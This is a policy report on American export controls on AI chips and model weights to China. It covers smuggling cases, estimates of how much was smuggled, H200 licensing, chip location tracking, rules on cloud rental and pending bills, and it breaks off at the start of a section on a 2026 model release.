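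On December 8, 2026, prosecutors added a fourth man to the case, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese national. The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that the group diverted servers partly on behalf of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware. According to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), prosecutors say Shao hid Megaspeed's role by ordering through his own companies, one of which develops parts for Chinese missiles and radar.

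A smaller case has produced firmer evidence because the main defendant, Alan Hao Hsu, admitted it. Hsu ran Hao Global in a suburb of Houston. Between October 2024 and May 2025, he and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, according to the Justice Department's *US authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) reports that Hsu bought the chips from a supplier in North Carolina and shipped them as "adapter modules" and "computer servers". Court papers described by CyberScoop show payments moving through accounts in Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore. Epoch AI counts only 1,776 of the chips as having reached China.

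Hsu and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025, and the court set his sentencing for February 2026. Two other men charged in the investigation, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, pleaded not guilty, according to The Wire China. Many of the chips in the case were H200s, and prosecutors announced it on the day in December 2025 that President Trump said he would allow H200 sales to China.

Two other prosecutions follow the same pattern. Janford Realtor, a Florida firm that sold no property despite its name, allegedly sent 400 A100s through Malaysia and Thailand. In October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, who ran the Californian reseller Earthmade Computer. Prosecutors accuse him of sending $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore (Uko, 2026, *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*).

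### Jensen Huang's two accounts

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in Taipei that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He said that Nvidia's newest systems weighed nearly two tons and that customers monitored themselves carefully. Prosecutors allege that $510 million worth of Super Micro's servers had gone to China in the weeks before he spoke. Nvidia repeated the statement that July, when the Financial Times estimated from sales contracts and interviews that Chinese dealers had sold over $1 billion worth of banned chips in three months, according to *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*.

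Huang gave a different answer to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law and had never knowingly diverted anything, and said the smuggling happened further along the supply chain, among "our customers' customers' customer". In her opening statement, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying repeatedly to justify selling chips to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

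Huang was more guarded about Megaspeed. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still investigating. Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's checks on its shipments, and Huang said Nvidia had come to suspect that the company was keeping some boxes from the inspectors. Nvidia's top lawyer then stopped sales to Megaspeed. Huang also acknowledged a past relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, which he had not reported to Nvidia's board or the government.

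Huang's testimony establishes that smuggling happens, but not how much. The Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* treats the scale of diversion as unresolved by the hearing. The testimony also shows the limits of relying on the seller for monitoring. Nvidia can inspect a customer and refuse to supply it again, but it profits from the sale and has no power to search a warehouse.

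### Estimates of the number smuggled

In an early study, *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) found only limited smuggling but expected more as Chinese demand grew. Three later estimates suggest smuggling did grow. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated the 2024 total in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, extended that figure to 2025, and Epoch AI made its own estimate for both years. The ranges in brackets have a 90% chance of containing the true number, according to each model. None of the three estimates covers 2026.

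| | Year | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 [17,000 to 772,000] | 103,000 [13,000 to 599,000] |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 [66,000 to 440,000] | 159,000 [64,000 to 419,000] |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 [123,000 to 388,000] | 312,000 [176,000 to 565,000] |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 [110,000 to 751,000] | 480,000 [189,000 to 1,289,000] |

An H100-equivalent is the processing power of one H100. An A100 counts as about a third of one, and a B200, from the Blackwell generation, as about two and a half. Because more powerful chips count for more, Epoch AI's figure tripled in a year although the number of chips rose by only two-thirds.

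CNAS estimated chip smuggling by looking at dealers in China. China does not forbid the resale of chips covered by American controls, so dealers advertise them, and reporters can count the dealers. Epoch AI used the same method and assumed that there were between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Taking the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale gives about 75 dealers selling 1,560 chips each, or about 118,000 chips in total. Epoch AI also assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such dealers, which would raise the total to about 144,000.

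Epoch AI then made a separate estimate from the exporting end. Indictments and news investigations describe missing or diverted chips equivalent to about 282,000 H100s. Epoch AI reduced this figure to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then scaled it up on the assumption that about a quarter of all smuggling has come to light. It estimated that about 530,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, compared with 700,000 from the dealer method. Its combined estimate is 660,000, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

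The two methods agree reasonably well, but both depend heavily on numbers nobody has measured. Epoch AI based its detection rate partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, and it says the true rate could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. Its list of cases also treats Megaspeed (about 111,000 H100-equivalents) and Company-1 (about 141,000) as separate. If the servers that prosecutors now link to Megaspeed include some of the same machines, the list counts them twice. Reporters compared the 136,000 processors Megaspeed had imported with the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia had catalogued at Megaspeed's sites. Some of the "missing" chips may still have been in boxes, as Huang told senators that servers often stay packed for weeks or months.

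Customs records provide a partial check on the scale of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that in 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion worth of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion worth leaving for China. At about $31,000 a chip, the price implied by the Super Micro case, the gap would represent roughly 100,000 chips. Some of those servers may not have contained banned chips, and customs figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but a gap this large is hard to reconcile with a trade of a few thousand chips.

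### Smuggled chips and China's total computing power

Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would be about a third of China's AI computing power. That share depends on an estimate of the legal supply, meaning lawful imports and Chinese-made chips, which Epoch's other figures imply was about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Smuggled chips would be about a fifth of the total at the low end of Epoch's smuggling range and more than half at the high end. CNAS's median estimate for 2024 alone was much lower, at 10% of China's training capacity, with a range of 1% to 40%.

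These totals exclude chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. American rules largely allowed such rentals until November 2026, so the totals understate the computing power available to Chinese developers.

### Penalties, profits and inspectors

Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips sell in China for about one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. At that markup, the $510 million worth of Super Micro servers, shipped over about three weeks, would have sold for $255 million to $510 million more than they cost, before subtracting bribes, freight and brokers' fees. That is two to four times the enforcement unit's budget for fiscal year 2026.

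The maximum civil fine for those servers would be about $1 billion, twice the manufacturer's price. To make smuggling unprofitable, BIS would have to collect the maximum fine on a quarter of shipments at the lower markup and on half at the higher one. The actual chance of collecting it is well below that. Dennis counts about $974 million in chips and servers across the four main cases, counting only $510 million for the Super Micro case. At $31,000 a chip, Epoch AI's central estimate of the number of chips smuggled comes to about $14.5 billion. Prosecutors have therefore brought charges over roughly 7% of the trade, or 20% if all $2.5 billion of Company-1's purchases went to China.

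Often the fine cannot be collected. The federal prosecutor in Houston said that Hao Global "had virtually no assets or resources". Prison is the stronger threat, with up to 20 years for violating the export control law. It has probably changed how anyone living in the United States weighs the risk, but it matters much less to a broker in Shenzhen. CNAS notes that China's long history of smuggling American technology has rarely led to criminal or civil penalties.

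BIS's 25 enforcement officials overseas cover far more than chips, and the Super Micro case suggests that some of the warehouses they visit will have been staged for them. The agency can act without inspections by adding foreign companies to its Entity List, which requires American firms to get a licence before supplying them. But in June David Feith, a former National Security Council official who favours tighter controls, told senators that additions in 2026 were on course to be the fewest in a decade. He said the government had also shelved a rule extending the list to subsidiaries after China threatened to retaliate (Feith, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*).

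BIS had held up some of Super Micro's shipments to Company-1 long before the indictment. Such a hold can stop later deliveries even when the evidence is too weak to prosecute.

### What the leaky ban still costs China

Defenders of the ban argue that China has far less computing power than it would have bought without the ban. The resale price is the best evidence for this, because buyers would not pay double for an H100 if they could get enough of them legally. A company with a fixed budget gets half to two-thirds as many chips from a smuggler as from Nvidia, and they come without Nvidia's support.

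It is harder to establish how many chips China lost because of the ban. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which China had about 1.9 million, or 9%. In late 2023 Nvidia said that China and other countries affected by the new rules had been providing 20 to 25% of its data-centre revenue. If China had kept a fifth of the world's chips, it would have had about 4.4 million, more than twice what it had even with smuggling. This comparison probably overstates the ban's effect, because American companies greatly increased their data-centre spending after 2023 and China's share would probably have fallen anyway. But the gap of 2.5 million is several times larger than the central estimate of smuggling, so the ban would still have worked even if most of the gap had other causes.

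Feith adds that executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly named the shortage of advanced chips as the main limit on their plans. They have some reason to exaggerate, because they can blame a foreign embargo for falling behind. Feith also treats smuggling as a sign that the controls hurt. It is to some extent, but by that reasoning every increase in smuggling would count as a success for the controls.

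As with drugs, the buyers willing to pay the most can still get chips, and an army will pay more than a start-up. Feith cites a Reuters report that two universities close to the Chinese military, both already on the Entity List, had bought Super Micro servers. The ban may therefore have limited China's commercial AI industry more than the military users it was mainly meant to stop.

### A hidden trade

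Because the trade is secret, the American government cannot say within a factor of five how many chips have reached China, let alone who has them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that officials cannot know how China uses its computing power or gets around the controls unless they can identify customers. If the sales were licensed, officials would at least have a list of buyers.

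This argument is strong for ordinary companies but weak for missile designers, who would not apply for a licence and might buy from companies that had one. But lawful sales would reduce the number of buyers using smugglers, and brokers who supply only the military would be easier to identify than brokers who also supply electrical appliance makers. One order of 2,400 H100s for an electrical appliance maker, worth $120 million, was large enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia, yet Epoch AI still lists the chips as smuggled.

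### Has the ban helped Chinese chipmakers?

Huang, the best-known advocate of the view that it has, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. Customers who cannot buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei and other Chinese designers instead, and have their engineers write software for Chinese chips. That software matters because Nvidia's advantage rests partly on the millions of programmers who know its tools.

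Chinese makers have gained market share. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* gives figures of 200,000 Huawei chips made in 2024 and about a million Nvidia chips delivered legally, which would make Huawei's share of the combined total 17%. Some of Huawei's processors contained dies that TSMC had unknowingly made for it. The research firm Bernstein forecast in 2025 that Chinese makers together would supply 55% of the country's AI chips by 2027.

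But market share is a poor measure of whether the ban speeds up chipmaking. Without Nvidia's million chips, Huawei's share of the two companies' 2024 supply would have risen from 17% to 100%, even if Huawei had made no more chips. Output and quality are better measures, and Chinese makers remain far behind on both. Feith cites estimates from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that Huawei would make chips equal to between 62,000 and 160,000 of Nvidia's B300s in 2026, about 1 to 2% of American production. That is roughly 150,000 to 600,000 H100-equivalents, so smugglers may have brought China about as much computing power in 2025 as Huawei, its leading chip designer, was expected to produce in 2026. Feith also says that Huawei's latest chip is still weaker than the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022.

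Chinese developers seem to share this judgement. CNAS found that of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025, only two had been trained on Chinese chips. The count is weak evidence about more recent models, and a developer using smuggled chips has reason not to disclose it.

It is also unclear how much of the Chinese effort the ban caused. Beijing set up its first national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the controls, and China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and drones without any comparable embargo. When Washington allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying the chips. Feith takes this kind of response as proof that Beijing would pursue self-reliance whatever the United States did. But the supply had just stopped and restarted within three months, which gave Beijing a new reason to want its own chips,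 so the episode is also consistent with Huang's view.

The chip ban gives Huawei more customers than it can serve, but the restrictions on chipmaking machines limit how many chips it can make. So far the restrictions on machines appear to have had the stronger effect. Feith complains that China still buys large amounts of equipment from Japanese and Dutch suppliers, and from American firms shipping from factories abroad. The more equipment China gets, the more likely the chip ban is to end up financing Nvidia's competitors.

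## Licensed chip sales and chip tracking

In July 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), which investigates the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about Nvidia's H20 chip, asking how Nvidia and BIS would monitor compliance and keep the chips from the Chinese army. In August, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed in a deal with President Trump to pay 15% of their Chinese revenue from the H20 and similar chips in return for licences. On December 8, Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's more powerful H200 and similar chips, in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government. BIS published its conditions for H200 sales in a rule in January 2026.

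### A detour through the United States

The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for licence applications, so the government could not charge the seller directly. Instead, it set licensing rules that favour routing the chips through the United States. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but the Bureau of Industry and Security reviews applications case by case only for exports from the United States. Applications to ship directly from Taiwan to China still face a presumption of denial.

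The chips therefore have to enter the United States first, where a laboratory tests them. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the government simultaneously raised tariffs on chips with the same performance. The law firm analysis on JD Supra links the tariff to the 25% fee Trump had announced. In effect, the government collects the fee as an import duty.

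If an H200 costs $30,000, the duty is $7,500, and the duties on about 40,000 chips would equal the $301 million that BIS requested for its whole enforcement unit. Duties go to the Treasury, so more sales bring the inspectors no extra money. The revenue also gives the administration a financial reason to approve licences.

The laboratory must have no stake in any party to the sale, and it chooses which chips to sample. BIS can disqualify the laboratory at any time, and the exporter then loses case-by-case review until it finds another. These safeguards make it hard to ship a more powerful chip as an H200.

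Several of the other conditions protect American customers more than they restrict Chinese ones. For example, the seller must certify that the exports will not take factory capacity away from chips for American users. Exports of each product are capped at half the total processing power of the units American customers have received since its launch, so the cap rises as long as Americans keep buying that product.

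After delivery, the Chinese buyer is responsible for screening remote users, although Chinese law obliges companies to assist state intelligence work. BIS can send an officer, but the Chinese commerce ministry has to agree to the visit. A buyer that wants to pass the chips to another company in China needs a new licence, which BIS would normally refuse. If the buyer passes them on anyway, BIS will find out only from a visit, an informant or a signal from the chips.

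### What BIS approved and what reached China

Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy chips by May 2026, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but that none had yet received any. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described more licensed buyers but negligible deliveries.

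Beijing caused much of the delay by requiring its own case-by-case import licences. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first limited deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. The US apparently allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, and most of those had to stay outside the mainland. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, but Beijing does not count it as part of the mainland, so chips stored there may satisfy both governments. This could explain a Reuters report, cited in Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November.

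A permissive licensing scheme can supply as much computing power as a poorly enforced ban. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) gives the fullest count of licences. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000. If most of the approved chips were H200s, which have the same processing score as H100s, the licences covered more computing power than Epoch AI's central estimate of everything smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

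Some of the approved buyers, including Alibaba and Tencent, are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. That list restricts military contracts but does not prohibit exports, so the approvals were not necessarily unlawful. The committee also said that Nvidia had asked to use "possible chip-smuggling fronts" as intermediaries. It did not say that they were confirmed fronts, and its chairman, Mast, sponsors a bill to tighten the controls.

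Officials also appear to have hurried. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff to speed up approvals. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he sometimes did so over other agencies' objections.

Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s by early December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The company told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it had earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the previous quarter.

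### The empty offices in Beijing

On November 7, 2026, the New York Times published an investigation of the approved companies (Swanson, Huang and Bradsher, 2026; also published in Turkish as *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi*). The reporters visited the registered address of New Matrix, a 17-month-old company, in an industrial park on the north-western edge of Beijing. They found an unfinished shell with wires hanging from the ceiling. The building's directory did not list the company, and the property managers had no record of it.

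According to Times of AI, BIS had approved New Matrix to assemble H200s into servers, though some reports described it as a buyer. The difference matters because the rule requires a description of physical security only for the "ultimate consignee", the party that finally receives the chips, so a company that handles thousands of chips on their way to the buyer may not be covered.

Corporate records connected two of New Matrix's main owners to companies associated with Wise Road, a private equity firm that the Commerce Department put on its Entity List in 2024. Two analysts thought New Matrix might be a front, and the company did not reply to the Times. In September the newspaper had found an apparently unused office at another approved company, Maginfra, which analysts link to Inspur, a server maker on the same list. These connections did not automatically bring New Matrix or Maginfra under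 the list's restrictions, because the government had shelved the rule that would have extended them to subsidiaries of listed companies.

The empty office doesn't prove diversion, because New Matrix may work somewhere else and the reporters did not trace any chips to a forbidden user. But visiting the address is about the simplest check there is, and BIS either did not do it or was not concerned by what it found. Liza Tobin, a former China director at the National Security Council, said she doubted that either the department or Nvidia was doing enough to make sure buyers followed the licence terms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*.

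BIS replied that it reviews every application carefully and had hired more than 90 enforcement officers in 2026. Nvidia's spokesman said it made no sense for the Chinese military to depend on American technology. About two dozen firms had clearance by then, including Baidu, the carmaker BYD and Tesla's Shanghai subsidiary. The reporters could test BIS's judgement because the licences identified the approved firms, whereas nobody can check a smuggler's customers this way.

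### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued a year before the H200 rule, sorted countries into three groups and measured their allowances in processing power. The figures below give the limits in H100s.

| Group | Countries | Limit on advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | The United States and 18 others, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan | None for most buyers |
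| Middle group | Most of the world, including India, Poland, Switzerland and Malaysia | About 50,000 per country through 2027, with more for approved operators |
| Arms-embargoed countries | China, Russia and about 20 others | Presumption of denial |

A data-centre company could get around the country caps by meeting security standards and reporting to BIS as an approved operator. An operator based in the United States or an allied country could then build in many countries with a single approval. It had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power within the allied group and could put no more than 7% in any one country outside it. An operator with a million H100s, for example, could have placed up to 70,000 in Malaysia. Operators based in the middle group could apply country by country, for up to about 320,000 chips each by the end of 2027.

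The caps would have limited diversion without anyone having to prove a buyer's intentions. Company-1's purchases in the Super Micro case, about 80,000 chips at $31,000 each, were well over the basic allowance for a whole country. But the rule exempted orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer. A smuggler with 50 shell companies could have ordered 85,000 chips that way, unless officials noticed that the companies were connected.

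BIS dropped the rule in May 2025, two days before most of its requirements were due to take effect. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation with burdensome paperwork and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. Nvidia had lobbied hard against it, and Poland and Switzerland had objected to being placed in the middle group. Trump was visiting the Gulf that week to promote large data-centre deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, whose chip imports the rule would have capped. Since BIS never enforced the caps, their effect on smuggling is unknown.

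### How a chip can show where it is

Location verification offers a way to watch chips after delivery without sending an officer to every site. The most promising method relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the server measures how long the exchange took. The distance d to the chip can be no greater than

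d = ½ × v × t

where v is the speed of the signal and t is the time for the round trip. Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres a second, or 200 kilometres in a millisecond. Suppose a server in Singapore questions a chip that is supposed to be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres away, and the reply takes 6 milliseconds. The chip is then at most 600 kilometres from Singapore. Guangzhou is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a chip there could not answer in less than 26 milliseconds.

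Bends in cables and delays from network equipment make a chip look farther away than it is, never closer. A fast reply therefore rules out distant places, but a slow one may just be due to congestion. Radio signals travel through air about 50% faster than light does in fibre, so a cautious regulator would set the limit in the Singapore example at 900 kilometres, which still excludes China.

The method needs more care near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, so even a chip that replies to a server there within 2 milliseconds could be in China. More servers would narrow down the location, since the chip must lie inside the circle around each one.

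The timing test is harder to fool than a check of the chip's internet address, which anyone can disguise with a rented server abroad. Satellite positioning is also a poor substitute because its signals are weak indoors and a cheap transmitter can imitate them. A smuggler who relays the server's request to China and back only adds to the delay. To defeat the test, the smuggler has to copy the chip's secret key into another device and leave that device in Malaysia. If every chip has its own key, this means extracting thousands of keys, but a flaw shared by all chips of the same model could make that much easier.

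A more ordinary problem is that a chip can't respond to a tracking check if it is switched off, still in its box or cut off from the internet. If BIS tracked a million chips and 1% stopped responding in a month for innocent reasons, that would produce 10,000 alarms, or 400 for each of the 25 enforcement officials BIS had overseas. Grouping the alarms by building would greatly reduce the work, because a lawful data centre rarely loses contact with all its chips at once.

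The main alternatives to checking chips remotely are inspections and attestations, which are written statements from owners. An inspector can examine a chip that doesn't respond to a remote check and ask who uses the ones that do, but may have to wait weeks for access. Attestations cost almost nothing, but they are worth little if the owner is dishonest. The Super Micro defendants, who allegedly used false leases, would presumably have signed false attestations too, but their replica servers could not have signed the random number used in a remote check.

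### The industry's doubts and Bill Foster's account

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require such a system for advanced chips sent abroad. As drafted, it would accept inspections, company attestations or signals from the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

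Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and former physicist who co-sponsors the bill, says he heard something different from Nvidia in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his interview with MIT Technology Review. He said Nvidia's representatives put nothing in writing, but their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions.

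This is one side's memory of an unrecorded conversation, but Nvidia's products support it. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. On November 30, 2026, it said it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) operating outside the United States to use the software. According to Faisal, the software can track processors for US government audits.

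Foster and the association may also be talking about different things. Software that reports a cooperative customer's location exists. A system that still works when the owner tries to deceive it is harder to build, and nobody has yet tested one on a large scale against determined smugglers. It therefore makes sense to start with trials, but the lack of testing is a weak argument for having no requirement at all, because even a check that smugglers can beat makes smuggling slower and more expensive.

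Security is a more serious objection. Nvidia has argued that hidden controls in a chip would give hackers a way in, and in July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned the company to explain whether the H20 contained a tracking or shutdown function. Foreign customers may prefer chips that don't send data to the US government. The objection is weaker for a tracking signal that reveals only how long the chip takes to reply than for a remote off-switch.

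Foster wants to go further in 2027 with a bill that would require an advanced chip to have a licence to operate and prevent it from connecting until it was verified. Smugglers would then gain nothing by keeping a chip from reporting, since an unverified chip would be useless. The bill would also create the kind of off-switch that Nvidia warns about, and an error in the licensing system could shut down lawful data centres.

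### Renting chips instead of buying them

Location checks can't catch a Chinese company that rents time on chips in Malaysia, sends in its data over the internet and downloads the trained model. A ban on selling chips to China doesn't stop this either, because the chips never enter the country. Renting for a short period is also much cheaper than buying. Ten thousand H100s would cost about $310 million at $31,000 each, while renting them for 30 days (7.2 million chip-hours) would cost about $14 million at $2 an hour.

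The November 2026 rule on remote access is meant to close this gap through the chip seller. However, the seller's information dates from the sale, and a data centre's customers can change every month, so the operator has to do the continuing checks.

Banks already make similar checks, known as "know your customer". Before opening an account, a cloud company would verify the customer's identity, owners and source of payment, and check the names against lists of restricted parties. It would then watch for suspicious activity, such as a small trading firm suddenly renting thousands of linked chips. If a customer's use passed a set threshold, the company would report the customer or ask for permission to continue. In January 2024, BIS proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report foreigners who trained certain large models.

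None of this requires the operator to read the customer's data, because its billing system already records how many chips a customer used and for how long. Splitting a large training run among ten operators to stay under the limit would be difficult, since the chips have to exchange results constantly. The work of running a finished model is much easier to split. A Chinese company can also rent through a shell company or a reseller, so the operator has to find out who the real user is, and it loses revenue if that turns out to be someone it can't serve.

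Rental still gives regulators one large advantage over sale, because an operator can cut off a customer within minutes, whereas nobody can recall a chip that has been sold to China. The threat of losing access also gives an operator much more control over a customer than a seller has over a buyer. Closely monitored rental abroad might therefore be safer than a licensed sale to China. That depends on operators actually checking their customers, and prosecutors now connect one cloud company, Megaspeed, to smuggled servers.

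### Three bills for the annual defence act

In December 2026 Congress was preparing to attach three chip bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. Together, the bills would impose a stricter ban and closer monitoring.

The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved its own version 42 to 2 in January (Roll Call, 2026), which set a minimum of two years (Bloomberg Government, *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win*, 2026). BIS already refuses such sales as a matter of policy, so the act would mainly stop a president from reversing that policy, as Trump did for the H200. It also covers Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres.

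H200 licences could continue, but Congress would have 30 days to block a licence by joint resolution. Congress has long had a similar power over arms sales but has never stopped one this way, because the president can veto the resolution. The 30-day notice may still be useful, since it would give members of Congress and reporters time to look up a buyer like New Matrix before the chips are shipped.

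The Chip Security Act would add tracking. According to Faisal, the Commerce Department could require either location tracking or inventory monitoring, so the act's effect would depend heavily on which one it chose. If it required only periodic statements from owners, the law would add little to the paperwork that smugglers already forge.

The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines from companies such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. Allied governments would have 150 days to align their controls with American ones. Negotiators replaced a complete ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement for American permission. The change is a substantial concession to ASML, which expected about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. The permission requirement would also give Washington some control over machines already installed there, because they break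 down without regular maintenance.

Nvidia had opposed earlier proposals. Senator Jim Banks, who sponsors the AI Overwatch Act, told Huang at the December 3 hearing that the company had spent $5 million lobbying against his bill and now claimed to support it. Banks had added the act to the Senate's defence bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee then advanced the defence bill, with all three measures, by 18 votes to 9, according to Forkast.

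The last approval the measures needed came from Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee. He first signalled his support on December 3, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). As of December 4, congressional leaders had not released the combined text, and none of the three bills was law.

Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026) quotes two forecasts from the morning of the hearing. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expected Trump to sign almost anything in a defence bill because he wanted its military spending. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, saw up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass, and expected the White House to demand concessions in return.

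## Controls on model weights

The three bills deal with chips and the machines that make them. But anyone who gets hold of a finished model's weights can skip the training run, and weights are much easier to move than chips.

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. That fits on a portable drive, and a one-gigabit internet connection can transfer it in a little over two hours. Nuclear inspectors can check a plant's plutonium stock for missing material, but an inventory of weights would not reveal a theft because the owner still has the original after it is copied.

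A single copied file of model weights can supply any number of users, whereas a chip smuggler has to take the risk again with each shipment. Chips also come from a few factories, carry serial numbers and eventually wear out. In February 2023 Meta released a model called LLaMA under a form of conditional permission, in which researchers applied for the weights and Meta sent them to those it approved. About a week later somebody posted the files on an internet forum. Meta sent takedown notices but could not get the copies back.

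A stolen model still needs chips to run. A few servers are enough for a small group, but serving millions of customers takes thousands of chips. Chip controls can therefore limit how many people a thief can serve with stolen weights, though they do little to stop a small team of hackers or weapon designers from using them.

### The Diffusion Rule's control on closed weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 contained the first American export control on model weights. The rule, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), required companies to get a licence to export a model's unpublished weights if training had taken at least 10^26 operations. An H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so reaching the threshold would take about 69 million chip-hours, or roughly $140 million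 at $2 an hour. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, Lennart Heim of RAND also put the computing cost above $100 million, and said that no model with published weights had yet passed the threshold.

BIS would normally have refused a licence for any country other than the 18 close allies. Companies based in the United States or those countries could also keep weights on servers in most other countries without a licence if they met security standards. The rule covered some foreign models too, because developers train most large models on chips made with American technology.

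BIS gave two reasons for such a strict policy. A terrorist group that obtained an advanced model's weights once could have the model's full capabilities permanently, and ordinary computers can store and send the weights. Because a single leak could cause lasting harm, a 99% compliance rate is not good enough.

The rule exempted published weights. A company that could not get a licence to send its weights to a customer in India could lawfully have posted them online for anyone to download. BIS relied on developers' commercial interest in keeping their best models private. It judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks "for now" because the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. Anyone could also train a published model further without bringing it under the control, as long as the additional training used no more than a quarter of the original computation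 or 2 × 10^25 operations, whichever was higher.

The control would also have loosened as open models improved. BIS exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, reasoning that nobody would bother to steal it. Each stronger open release, including a Chinese one, would therefore have exempted more closed models from the licence requirement.

BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule in May 2025 without enforcing it, but the weights control stayed in the regulations until November 2026. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), BIS sent the White House a final rule in February 2026, apparently the one rescinding parts of the Diffusion Rule, and withdrew it in March. The law firm Pillsbury said companies had to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance in the meantime.

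### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners, who used it to find and fix software vulnerabilities.

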